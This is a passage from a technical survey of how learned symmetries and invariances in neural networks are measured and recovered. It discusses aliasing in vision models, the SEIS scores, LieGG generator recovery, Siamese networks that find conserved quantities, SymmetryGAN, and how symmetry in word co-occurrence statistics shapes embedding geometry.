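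Nonlinear functions, which a network applies to each activation separately, also cause aliasing. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and the new frequency may be too high for the grid. Aliasing causes no error when an image moves by a whole number of pixels, because the same values appear in new places. The error appears only when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, so only tests with fractional shifts detect it. Gruver and colleagues found that these tests gave very different results about which layers mattered, depending on whether the error was divided by the number of activations or by the square root of that number.

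In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In the transformers and Mixers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for translation, rotation and other continuous transformations, which suggests a common cause. Blurring the activations before downsampling reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce it more.

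The models' learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images, which differ more from the training data. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

Later work supports the role of aliasing. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as established for ordinary convolutional layers and extends the analysis to the layers that rescale activations. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned a small vision transformer, XCiT-Nano, to suppress aliasing. They compared it with the original and with a version that guarantees consistency only for whole-pixel shifts:

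| Version | Accuracy | Same label after whole-pixel shift | Same label after half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| Whole-pixel guarantee | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |

The middle row shows that a model can pass every whole-pixel test and still change its answer after a smaller shift. Average accuracy can obscure large drops for particular shifts. In the last column, an adversary who chooses the shift cuts the original model's accuracy by 17.5 points. The redesign also changed the padding at the image edges and removed the position codes, so reduced aliasing may not account for the whole gain.

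Michaeli and Soudry also state that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, which seems to contradict Gruver and colleagues. But they cite earlier work for this claim, and the experiment in the table compares versions of one transformer. Their larger original model had an accuracy of 82.0% and kept its label after 89.8% of half-pixel shifts, which fits the earlier finding that more accurate models are more consistent. The evidence on aliasing is consistent, but it remains unresolved which of the two designs is more sensitive to small shifts.

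### Training data as a source of invariance

If the design of a network does not determine its invariances, they may come from its training data. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, studied this in a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured the cosine distance $d$ between the activations of an image and its transformed copy in the last layer before the classifier. They then compared it with the distance $b$ between an image and a transformed copy of a different image:

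$$\text{Inv} = \frac{b - d}{b}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect invariance, and 0 means the copy is as far from its original as from an unrelated image.

In both networks, training raised invariance to translation and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. It left average invariance to zooming unchanged and lowered invariance to rotation and shear. Standard data augmentation (random crops and mirror images) increased translation invariance only slightly. The transformer was slightly more invariant to translation than ResNet18, even before training. Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that the data themselves are the main source of invariance.

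To test this further, they examined how ImageNet photographs vary within each class by finding which transformation of one image brought it closest to another image of the same class. The best transformation for each class raised the similarity by 3.36% on average, but no single transformation helped across all classes. Rotation worked best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, because fabrics have no right way up. The transformations to which the networks had become more invariant in training were more likely to rank among the top five for a class.

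This match is suggestive, but Bouchacourt and colleagues computed the similarities with a ResNet18 trained on the same photographs. A transformation that this network ignores barely changes the similarity, so it ranks above the many that lower it. Some of the match could come from the network rather than the photographs. They also never trained a network on photographs with one kind of variation removed. The digit experiment by Lawrence and colleagues is closer to such a test because they compared training with and without rotated digits.

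### Separating equivariance from invariance

A layer's activations can change under a transformation either because the layer has lost information or because the same information has moved elsewhere in the layer. *SEIS* (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores; Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) introduces two scores that distinguish these cases.

In a convolutional layer, each image produces a stack of grids, one per channel. SEIS turns every grid into a column of numbers with one row per position, and collects the columns from all images into a matrix. The transformed images give a second matrix. After discarding minor variation and keeping 99% of the variance, a standard technique called canonical correlation analysis looks for pairs of weightings, $w_i$ for the originals and $v_i$ for the transformed images, whose weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. With $r$ pairs and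 correlations $\rho_i$, the scores are

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i\,\frac{|w_i \cdot v_i|}{|w_i|\,|v_i|}.$$

Suppose a transformation moves a signal from position 1 to position 2. The best weightings pick out position 1 in the originals and position 2 in the transformed copies. The weighted signals have a correlation of 1, so this pair of weightings adds fully to equivariance, but the weightings are at right angles, so the pair adds nothing to invariance. Lin and colleagues checked both scores on digit images with known answers. The scores were near 1 when nothing changed and near 0 for random activations. Shifting, scaling or rotating the activations left equivariance above 0.85 but sharply reduced invariance.

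They then applied small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale to the input images. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, while invariance was very low in the middle layers and recovered to 0.14 at the end. In a vision transformer, equivariance stayed between 0.44 and 0.59 and invariance between 0.03 and 0.06. These low invariance scores are compatible with the high translation scores that Bouchacourt and colleagues found, because that study measured one summary vector per image, while SEIS measures activations position by position.

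Augmenting the training data with the same kinds of transformation raised invariance in the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. The 2021 study found only a slight gain, perhaps because random crops mostly repeat variation that photographs already contain, whereas Lin and colleagues also added rotations. The rise in equivariance also revises the conclusion of Kvinge and colleagues, who found almost no such growth inside networks trained with augmentation. They assumed that rotating an image simply rotates each channel's grid, so their measure would miss any other regular change. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* avoids this assumption and likewise finds that augmentation usually makes activations more consistent under transformation.

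The same paper shows how a wrong assumption can hide an exact equivariance. A filter that detects left-to-right changes in brightness reverses the sign of its output when the image is rotated by a half turn. A test that assumes the output only rotates with the image would find a large error. The paper instead calculates how much information the outputs for the original and rotated images share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, the result is 1 for a half turn and 0.195 for a quarter turn. For larger networks, the paper compares which images have similar activations before and after the transformation. This second test also assumes that the transformation preserves distances between activations. Both tests can rule out equivariance, but neither can prove it or distinguish it from invariance.

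The local equivariance error and the SEIS equivariance score both failed on some networks with exact equivariance built in, because rotation mixed the networks' channels. Claims of invariance avoid this problem because the output is always expected to stay the same. But $S_{\text{inv}}$ ignores scale and sign, so a layer would still count as perfectly invariant if all its activations doubled.

### Only the transformations on the list

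All these methods can find only the invariances that someone thought to test. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle a change of background, because nobody has a group of transformations for it. In the search by Bouchacourt and colleagues, 78% of the best transformations changed an image's appearance and 22% changed its geometry, so a study limited to rotations and shifts would have missed most of them.

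Precisely measuring invariance to one transformation can miss a simple invariance to another. For $x^2 + 1.1y^2$, the rotation test at (1, 1) finds a 5% deviation from invariance. But along the step $(-1.1y, x)$, the rate of change is $-2.2xy + 2.2xy = 0$ at every point. The function is therefore exactly invariant to motion around an ellipse, which no number of rotation tests would reveal.

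## Recovering unknown symmetries from a trained network

A researcher who does not know which transformation to test can treat its generator as an unknown and solve for it. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) does this using the gradients of a trained network. Another approach is to train a network to recognise related inputs and then look for a formula for what they have in common.

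### Solving for the generator

LieGG starts from the same condition for a linear symmetry as Karjol and colleagues, $\nabla F(x) \cdot Bx = 0$. Here $F$ is the network's output and $B$ is the unknown generator. Written out entry by entry, the condition is

$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,B_{ij}\,x_j = 0.$$

An exact symmetry satisfies this condition at every input, but LieGG imposes it only at the data points. At each point we know the input and can compute the gradient, so the condition becomes a linear equation in the unknown entries $B_{ij}$, with coefficients $x_j\,\partial F/\partial x_i$.

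Each data point therefore gives one row of coefficients. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ unknowns, so the rows form a matrix $\mathcal{E}$ with $n^2$ columns, which Moskalev and colleagues call the network polarization matrix. If $b$ lists the entries of $B$, the system is $\mathcal{E}b = 0$.

A real network rarely satisfies these equations exactly, so LieGG uses singular value decomposition to find approximate solutions. This gives candidate matrices $B$ of unit length, at right angles to each other, each with a singular value. The singular value is the length of $\mathcal{E}b$, so it measures how fast the output changes across the whole dataset when the inputs move along that candidate. The candidates with singular values near zero are the recovered generators.

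For $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$, with $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ again as the rows of $B$, the condition is

$$2x^2\,a + 2xy\,b + 2xy\,c + 2y^2\,d = 0.$$

Three data points are enough to find the answer:

| Data point | Coefficients of $a, b, c, d$ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | $a = 0$ |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | $d = 0$ |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | $b = -c$ |

The only solutions are multiples of the rotation generator, which has $b = -1$ and $c = 1$. The singular values are 2.61, 2, 1.08 and 0, and the zero corresponds to rotation.

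For $x^2 + 1.1y^2$, the same three points give $a = d = 0$ and $b = -1.1c$. With $c = 1$, the solution sends $(x, y)$ to $(-1.1y, x)$, which generates motion around an ellipse. Rotation tests could not reveal this motion.

Moskalev and colleagues derive their condition from a theorem about a function that is zero on the dataset and nowhere else, such as $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ for points on the unit circle. The generators for such a function describe transformations that map the dataset to itself. A digit classifier is not a function of this kind, and they describe theirs as only an approximate substitute. For a classifier, it is safer to read the result as a claim about the model, that small steps along the generator barely change its output at the data points.

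### Missing data and saturated classifiers

Suppose that (1, 0) is the only data point. Then $a$ must be zero, but $b$, $c$ and $d$ can take any values, so there are three independent solutions:

- $b$ alone gives the direction $(y, 0)$, a horizontal shear.
- $c$ alone gives the direction $(0, x)$, a vertical shear.
- $d$ alone gives the direction $(0, y)$, a vertical stretch.

Rotation, which is the vertical shear minus the horizontal shear, is one of the solutions. It is the only true symmetry of the function in this three-dimensional family, and the other solutions appear because data is missing. For example, the vertical stretch is a solution because it doesn't move the point (1, 0), but at (1, 1) it would change $f$ at a rate of 2.

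With $N$ data points and $n^2$ unknowns, at least $n^2 - N$ independent solutions remain. Adding a point reduces the number of independent solutions only if its row is linearly independent of the existing rows. A thousand points on the $x$-axis would all give multiples of the row (2, 0, 0, 0), leaving the same three solutions.

False symmetries can also come from the network's output. Many classifiers end with a function that squeezes a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and this function is almost flat once the classifier is confident. Take a classifier that gives the probability

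$$p(x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10x}},$$

so it mainly checks whether $x$ is positive. At $x = 2$, the gradient of $p$ is about 0.00000002. If every data point has $x$ of at least 2, every entry of the polarization matrix is close to zero, and so are all four singular values. Every matrix then looks like a symmetry, including rotation. But a quarter turn carries (2, 1) to (−1, 2), where the probability falls from nearly 1 to about 0.00005.

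Using the score $10x$ instead of the probability solves the problem here. Its gradient is (10, 0) everywhere, so the condition becomes $10(ax + by) = 0$, which forces $a = b = 0$. The remaining solutions change only $y$, which has no effect on this classifier's output. Moskalev and colleagues also use scores in their digit experiments, after scaling each image's list of scores to length 1. Comparing each singular value with the largest one also helps, because if all of them are tiny, the network may have stopped responding to its inputs.

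### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

Moskalev and colleagues define two measures of what a network has learned. The symmetry variance is

$$\mathcal{V} = \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{|D|},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value and $|D|$ is the number of data points. It is the average squared rate at which the output changes along the best generator found. For a small step of size $t$, the mean squared change in the output is about $t^2\mathcal{V}$. This approximation ignores higher powers of $t$, so a low variance does not guarantee that a half turn leaves the output alone. Nobody needs to know the true symmetry to compute the variance.

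Computing the symmetry bias requires knowing the true symmetry, because the bias is the distance between a recovered generator and the nearest generator of the true symmetry group. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two generators' entries. For rotations, the nearest true generator is the nearest antisymmetric matrix.

The function $x^2 + 1.1y^2$ shows how bias and variance differ. Its variance is 0 because it is exactly invariant to motion along its elliptical level curves. The generator of that motion, scaled to unit length, has off-diagonal entries −0.740 and 0.673, while the nearest rotation generator has −0.706 and 0.706. If the true symmetry were rotation, the bias would therefore be about 0.05. A network with these values would have learned a slightly wrong symmetry perfectly. High variance with no bias would instead mean that the network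 had learned the right symmetry but followed it only loosely.

Like other unnormalised measures, the variance depends on the scale of the network's output.

### Experiments with perceptrons

Moskalev and colleagues tested LieGG on multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with no built-in symmetry. Their first task was to learn a function of two vectors in five-dimensional space:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sin\|x_1\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_2\|^3 + \frac{x_1 \cdot x_2}{\|x_1\|\,\|x_2\|}.$$

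The function depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating both vectors together does not change its value. Its symmetry group is O(5), the rotations and reflections of five-dimensional space. Rotations in five dimensions have ten independent generators, one for each pair of axes. After training, the polarization matrix had ten singular values near zero, and the corresponding generators had almost no symmetry bias. The network learned accurate generators even from a small training set, and more training data mainly lowered the variance.

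As a check, Moskalev and colleagues applied LieGG to an untrained network with O(5) symmetry built in, and both measures were zero. They also found that 0.25% of the training samples were enough to extract the symmetry from the trained network as precisely as the full set.

The second task was to classify handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Moskalev and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron with 40,000 parameters and a six-layer one with 160,000. LieGG recovered approximate rotation from both, but the two-layer network's generator was noisier and included some scaling and shearing. Both networks' singular values were further from zero than in the first task, so neither network was fully invariant. On this task, LieGG needed at least 5% of the training images to estimate the bias precisely. It also recovered rotation from a perceptron trained on randomly rotated photographs from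 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

They then varied the number of parameters from 40,000 to 200,000 and the number of hidden layers from one to five. Networks with more parameters had lower variance and bias. With the number of parameters fixed, deeper networks had lower variance, but their bias fluctuated beyond three hidden layers. Across these networks, accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with the symmetry variance and −0.31 with the symmetry bias, so more accurate networks tended to be more invariant and to have learned something closer to rotation.

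These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that a straight-line fit on the variance would account for about 24% of the differences in accuracy, and a fit on the bias for about 10%. Some equally accurate networks had learned the symmetry to different degrees. The number of parameters may also explain part of the link, since larger networks could be both more accurate and more invariant without either property causing the other.

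In a final experiment, Moskalev and colleagues measured the invariance of each layer in a seven-layer perceptron. They trained the first three layers as a separate small network, then put them back and continued training. This made the intermediate layers more invariant than ordinary training did and brought their generators closer to rotation. The last two layers, however, ended up almost the same under every training method. Networks with nearly the same invariance at the output can therefore differ in how invariant their intermediate layers are.

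### Four parameters for an image

Moskalev and colleagues' claim that their method works "without prior knowledge of symmetries in the data" needs qualifying for images. A 28-by-28 digit image has 784 pixels, so a general linear transformation of the pixels has 784², or 614,656, unknown entries. Even 60,000 images would leave at least 554,656 independent solutions.

LieGG therefore searches only for transformations that move the pixels around. The unknown is a 2-by-2 matrix $B$ that acts on the position $p$ of each pixel, measured from the centre of the image. If $I(p)$ is the brightness at $p$, the condition becomes

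$$\sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial I(p)}\;\nabla I(p) \cdot Bp = 0.$$

The first factor is the network's response to one pixel, and the second is how fast that pixel's brightness changes as the picture moves. Brightness jumps from pixel to pixel, so Moskalev and colleagues first blur the images to make this rate meaningful. The polarization matrix now has only four columns.

The four parameters cover rotation about the centre, uniform scaling, and two kinds of stretching and shearing. No combination of them is specified in advance, so finding rotation is a real result. But the method cannot find shifts, changes of brightness or changes of background. Moskalev and colleagues call the restriction a strong prior and note that it has proved useful in vision. The five-dimensional experiment has a similar but milder restriction. It uses the same 5-by-5 matrix for both vectors, which leaves 25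 unknowns instead of 100.

The method also misses any symmetry that cannot be built from small steps. For example, $x^2 + y$ is unchanged when $x$ becomes $-x$, but the condition for a linear generator forces all four entries of $B$ to be zero. For the same reason, LieGG would miss the left-right flips that barely affect most channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

The digit code in the paper's appendix takes the gradient of the sum of the ten class scores, so a transformation that raised one score and lowered another by the same amount would pass as a symmetry, even if it changed the label. Using a separate row for each class would prevent this.

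### Learning the conserved quantity

LieGG finds the transformation that leaves an output unchanged. A second approach finds a formula for the quantity that stays the same. *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) applied it to three physical systems where the invariant quantities were already known.

A Siamese network consists of two identical copies of one network, which process two inputs $x$ and $x'$ separately. In this design each copy ends in a single neuron, the bottleneck, so it reduces its input to one number, $f(x)$. The full network then computes

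$$F(x, x') = \text{sigmoid}\big(w\,(f(x) - f(x'))^2 + b\big),$$

where the sigmoid function turns the result into the probability that the two inputs are unrelated. For the first system, special relativity, a related pair consists of the time and position of one event as two observers in relative motion measure them. Wetzel and colleagues generated 50,000 such pairs and made unrelated pairs by shuffling the partners.

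The network can tell the pairs apart only if $f$ gives nearly the same number for related inputs and usually different numbers for unrelated ones. For example, if two points in the plane are related when a rotation about the origin carries one to the other, $f = x^2 + y^2$ works, but a constant function fails because it makes every pair look related.

To identify $f$ after training, Wetzel and colleagues fitted the bottleneck's output with polynomials in the inputs, raising the degree until the fit was accurate. They scored each fit by the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 for a formula no better than a constant.

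| System | Formula recovered (rounded) | Known quantity | Test accuracy on pairs | Test fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in special relativity | $88(-t^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2) - 60$ | Spacetime interval | 92% | 0.989 |
| Planet orbiting a star | $-403(xv_y - yv_x)$ | Angular momentum | 97% | 0.994 |
| Planet, angular momentum fixed | $90(\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - 1/r)$ + constant | Energy | 99% | 0.908 |
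| Electric and magnetic fields | $-170\,(E \cdot B) + 53$ | $E \cdot B$ | 94% | 0.990 |
| Fields, $E \cdot B$ fixed | $-216(\lvert E\rvert^2 - \lvert B\rvert^2) + 14$ | $\lvert E\rvert^2 - \lvert B\rvert^2$ | 92% | 0.996 |

The first orbit experiment shows that a network need not use every conserved quantity. A planet's energy is also constant along its orbit, but the bottleneck's output did not correlate with energy, since angular momentum was enough to separate the pairs. The output correlated with energy only when Wetzel and colleagues gave every planet the same angular momentum and trained again. The same procedure found the second quantity for electromagnetic fields. For events in relativity, it produced a network with 57% test accuracy, barely better than guessing. This is consistent with the spacetime interval being the only invariant there, as is already known, but Wetzel and colleagues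 point out that a network too weak to learn another invariant would also fail.

The energy experiment also shows the method's main weakness. Polynomials in position and velocity gave no clear answer, because energy contains the term $1/r$, where $r$ is the planet's distance from the star. Wetzel and colleagues compared the bottleneck's output with the system's known conserved quantities, found that it correlated strongly with energy, and added $1/r$ to the inputs by hand. A polynomial of degree two then fitted well. Higher degrees fitted the training data slightly better, but the test score fell to 0.79 at degree three and −0.04 at degree four. In an unfamiliar system, researchers would have no known formula to compare with the output, so they would have to guess which family of formulas to try. Wetzel and colleagues suggest symbolic regression, an automated search over formulas, as a future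 improvement.

Even with the right family, the bottleneck may not compute the familiar form of a quantity. If $r$ separates the pairs, so do $r^2$ and $\ln r$. Wetzel and colleagues rely on such a distortion being nearly linear over a small range of outputs.

Wetzel and colleagues argue that their network has learned to "understand" physical concepts. The formulas show what each network computes, which its accuracy could not reveal. But the training pairs already give the network much of the answer. In the relativity and electromagnetism experiments, the researchers created the related pairs by applying the symmetry transformations, so the network only had to find what those transformations preserve. The orbit experiments required less prior knowledge, because two observations of one planet form a related pair. The method also needs a network built with a bottleneck, so it can't explain an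 arbitrary trained network.

### Nonlinear and symbolic generators

LieGG finds only linear transformations, but many symmetries in physics are nonlinear. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (Hu, Li and Lin, 2025) replaces LieGG's matrix with a weighted sum of functions from a library chosen in advance. For two inputs, the library might contain $1, x, y, x^2, xy$ and $y^2$. The weights enter the symmetry condition linearly, so singular value decomposition still finds them.

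The function $x^3 + y$ has no linear symmetry, but this library contains a nonlinear one. A step $(v_1, v_2)$ leaves the function unchanged when $3x^2 v_1 + v_2 = 0$. If both components are at most quadratic, $v_1$ has to be constant, and the only solution up to scale is $(-1, 3x^2)$. Adding cubic terms to the library gives three independent solutions, and adding quartic terms gives six. The number of generators therefore depends on the library, and a large enough library brings back the problem that every smooth function has invariances.

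Hu and colleagues designed their method, LieNLSD, for differential equations, which restrict the answer much more. A symmetry of a differential equation turns every solution into another solution. One of their examples is a form of Burgers' equation, which describes flow with diffusion:

$$u_t = u_{xx} + (u_x)^2,$$

where the subscripts denote derivatives. They estimate the derivatives from simulated data and train a network to predict $u_t$ from $u$ and its spatial derivatives. A generator may change $t$, $x$ and $u$, and these changes also alter the derivatives in a way that must agree with the equation. Hu and colleagues prove that this requirement, too, is linear in the unknown weights. With a library of terms up to second order, there are only 30 unknowns. A final step rewrites the solutions with as few terms as possible, so that people can read them.

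These generators act on the position and value of the field at each point. A linear transformation of a whole field on a 100 by 100 grid would need a matrix with 100 million entries.

LieNLSD found six generators for Burgers' equation, 20 for the two-dimensional wave equation and six for a Schrödinger equation. It also recovered linear symmetries from a network that classifies particle jets by whether they came from a top quark. The seven generators it found were three rotations, three changes to a moving frame and one overall scaling.

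Hu and colleagues say their method can determine the number of generators, but again that number depends on the chosen library. Nine of the 20 generators for the wave equation add another solution of the equation to $u$. Any solution can be added, so there are infinitely many such generators, and these nine are the ones the library can express. The library also misses some generators for Burgers' equation. The quantity $e^u$ satisfies the linear heat equation, so adding a constant to $e^u$ gives another solution. The generator of this change is $e^{-u}$, which the library can't express because it is not a polynomial.

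The list of six symmetries for the Schrödinger equation is also incomplete. It omits a change to a moving frame that shifts $x$ at the rate $t$ and turns the phase of the wave at the rate $x$. This change is a symmetry of the equation and contains no term above second order.

Hu and colleagues also used their generators to create extra training data for a neural network that solves differential equations. On average over three runs, the error in long simulations fell by 23% for Burgers' equation, 44% for the heat equation and 18% for the KdV equation, which describes shallow water waves. Extra data created from known symmetries gave similar gains. For Burgers' equation, though, the variation in error between runs was larger than the improvement.

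*LieDiscover* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to choose the whole library of expressions in advance. For Burgers' equation, the search starts from $1, t, x$ and $u$. A program trained by reinforcement learning then proposes one new expression at a time. It earns a reward when the larger library reveals more symmetries, with simpler expressions preferred. In tests on eight differential equations, the method recovered generators containing exponentials, trigonometric functions and high powers.

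The risk of false solutions rises as the library grows. Li and colleagues attribute them to finite samples, as with the single point (1, 0), and to redundancy among the library's functions. For example, if the library contains $1$, $\sin^2 x$ and $\cos^2 x$, then $1 - \sin^2 x - \cos^2 x$ is always zero, so it satisfies every condition but describes no motion. LieDiscover checks its candidates for both problems.

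However, LieDiscover first fits an explicit equation to the data and takes the derivatives from it, so its generators describe that equation rather than a trained network. LieNLSD does use a trained network, but mainly to approximate an unknown law. Its tests used simulated physics, and it hasn't yet been used to explain a network whose task isn't governed by such a law.

All these methods look for one set of generators that holds across the whole dataset. Yet a handwritten 6 can be rotated less than a 0 before it stops being recognizable as the same digit. *LieAugmenter* describes an earlier method, InstaAug, which learns a different range of transformations for each image. InstaAug captures such local invariances, but someone must specify the candidate transformations beforehand.

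### Predicting well without learning the symmetry

Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka raise a more basic objection in *LieAugmenter*. Methods that extract symmetries from a trained network assume that the network had to learn the symmetry to predict well, but a network with many parameters and limited data may not have to. The paper's results on rotated digits are consistent with this. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.2% accuracy with an equivariance error of 5.5, while the paper's method reached 99.1% with an error of 3.1. The perceptrons of Moskalev and colleagues also support the objection, because they were equally accurate but differed in their degree of invariance.

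This objection is serious for a physicist who wants to discover the symmetry of a task, because a successful network can lack that symmetry. But for someone who wants to explain the network, the absence of a symmetry is a correct and useful finding. For example, the classifier that Lawrence and colleagues trained only on the original digits had not learned rotation invariance, and a good method should show that.

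LieAugmenter avoids the assumption by learning the generators and the prediction network together. During training, it transforms each input with the current generators and penalises wrong predictions on the transformed inputs. Transformations that conflict with the task raise this penalty, so training moves the generators away from them. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the method recovered generators consistent with the six that rotate and shift a molecule in space. It predicted one orbital energy with an average error of 37.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 52.7 without added transformations and 36.5 with the known symmetry.

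This approach does not explain an existing model, because training pushes the network towards the symmetry that the method outputs. Other methods use no prediction network and search for transformations that preserve the data distribution.

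## Finding symmetries in the data and predicting the model's geometry from them

For some families of words, such as the months of the year, a symmetry in the training text predicts how a language model arranges its representations of those words. The symmetry explains why the geometric pattern arises, but only experiments on the model can show whether its computations use the pattern.

### Searching with a generator and a discriminator

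SymmetryGAN, the method of Desai and colleagues, adapts the generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. In the usual version, a generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and a discriminator learns to separate artificial data from real data. SymmetryGAN gives the generator the real dataset instead of random numbers. The generator $g$ is then a transformation with adjustable parameters, and the discriminator's output $d(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is an original data point. Both train on the loss

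$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[\ln d(x) + \ln(1 - d(g(x)))\big],$$

which the discriminator lowers and the generator raises. If $g$ preserves the distribution, nothing separates the originals from the transformed copies. The best discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and the loss reaches its ceiling of $2\ln 2$, about 1.39.

In their simplest experiment, Desai and colleagues used a bell curve centred on 0.5 and searched among maps of the form $g(x) = b + cx$. Only the identity and the reflection $1 - x$ preserve this curve. Runs that started with a positive slope $c$ ended at the identity, and runs that started with a negative slope ended at the reflection. No run crossed from one to the other, because the slope would have had to pass through zero, where $g$ maps all the data to one point.

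A badly chosen search space can produce a false symmetry. When Desai and colleagues fixed $b$ at 1, runs with a positive starting slope stopped at $1 + 0.5x$, the best map they could reach, even though it halves the spread of the data. They point out that the error can be detected because the loss stays below $2\ln 2$, and that a new discriminator trained on the finished map would do better than chance.

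They then applied the method to simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Each collision produces two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and the data contain the two components of each jet's momentum in the plane perpendicular to the beam. Although the generator could rotate the jets by different angles, it learned to rotate both by the same angle. This is expected because the jets fly apart in nearly opposite directions.

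A wider search covered all rotations of the four-dimensional data, which have six parameters. Desai and colleagues checked the results by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure whether each jet's direction stayed evenly spread around the circle. Random four-dimensional rotations gave average divergences of 0.37 and 0.34 for the two jets, compared with 0.0058 and 0.0090 for the discovered rotations. Two samples from an even distribution had a divergence of 0.0010, so the discovered rotations were close to exact symmetries but still distinguishable from them on average.

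This check isn't enough, because rotating one jet and leaving the other in place would also keep each jet's direction evenly spread, even though it would destroy the back-to-back pattern. A full check has to compare all four numbers together, as a new discriminator would.

### Testing a proposed symmetry

Tombs and Lester turn such a comparison into a statistical test of a symmetry that someone has proposed in advance. In the basic version, a classifier trains on equal numbers of real and transformed items and then labels items that it has not seen. Its score is

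$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i - \ln\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the correct label of item $i$. Guessing ½ every time scores 0, and perfect prediction scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 scores 0.18. One that is 90% confident but right only half the time scores −0.51.

A clearly positive $Q$ on new data is evidence against the symmetry, because no classifier can reliably beat guessing when the two distributions are the same. Tombs and Lester report the score with its standard error, so readers can judge whether it could be due to chance. The asymmetry may still come from the detector or the software rather than from nature.

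A score near zero or below means only that this classifier, trained on these data, did not refute the symmetry. Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on zero and the proposed symmetry doubles every value. The doubled data are wider, but a logistic regression on $x$ can't detect this, because no single threshold separates a narrow curve from a wide one with the same centre. Small samples can also hide an asymmetry. If the best classifier would be right 52% of the time, its accuracy on 100 test items would vary by about 5 points through chance, so the extra 2 points would be too small to detect. With 10,000 items, the chance variation falls to half a point.

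The choice of transformation also limits what a test can show. Rejecting symmetry under a half turn rules out full rotation symmetry, because a half turn is a rotation, but passing the test doesn't establish symmetry at any other angle.

Detectors miss some events, which complicates the comparison. If a detector records 1% of events in one direction and all of them in another, an event moved from the first direction to the second needs a weight of 100 to make the comparison fair. A few such events could dominate the result. Tombs and Lester avoid these weights by giving the classifier each real event alongside its transformed copy and having it pick the real one.

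### From word counts to geometry

A model need not share the symmetries of its data, so a theory connecting the two must describe what training does with the data's statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) provides such a theory for word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate probabilities. The theory starts from the matrix

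$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of $M$ is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 when they appear together twice that often. Earlier work showed that word2vec, a standard embedding method, approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of $M$. Multiplying an eigenvector by $M$ only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

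Karkada and colleagues assume that the matrix entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. The matrix is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. The co-occurrence statistics are therefore invariant to moving every month forward by one.

Number the months from 0 to 11, and let $c(d)$ be the entry for months $d$ steps apart around the year. Multiplying the matrix by the wave $\cos(2\pi km/12)$, which goes through $k$ cycles in a year, gives

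$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = \left[\sum_{d=0}^{11} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}.$$

The sine terms cancel because $d$ months forward and $d$ months back have the same entry. The result is the original wave multiplied by the factor in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The same calculation for the sine wave gives the same $\lambda_k$. These waves are the Fourier modes of the year.

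Suppose, with invented numbers, that $c$ is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation, down to 1/64 at six months. The eigenvalue for $k = 0$, which belongs to a constant pattern, is 2.95. Subtracting the average of the twelve vectors removes this pattern. The next eigenvalues are 1.98 for $k = 1$ and 0.98 for $k = 2$, and the rest are smaller. The two leading coordinates of month $m$ are therefore

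$$0.58\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right).$$

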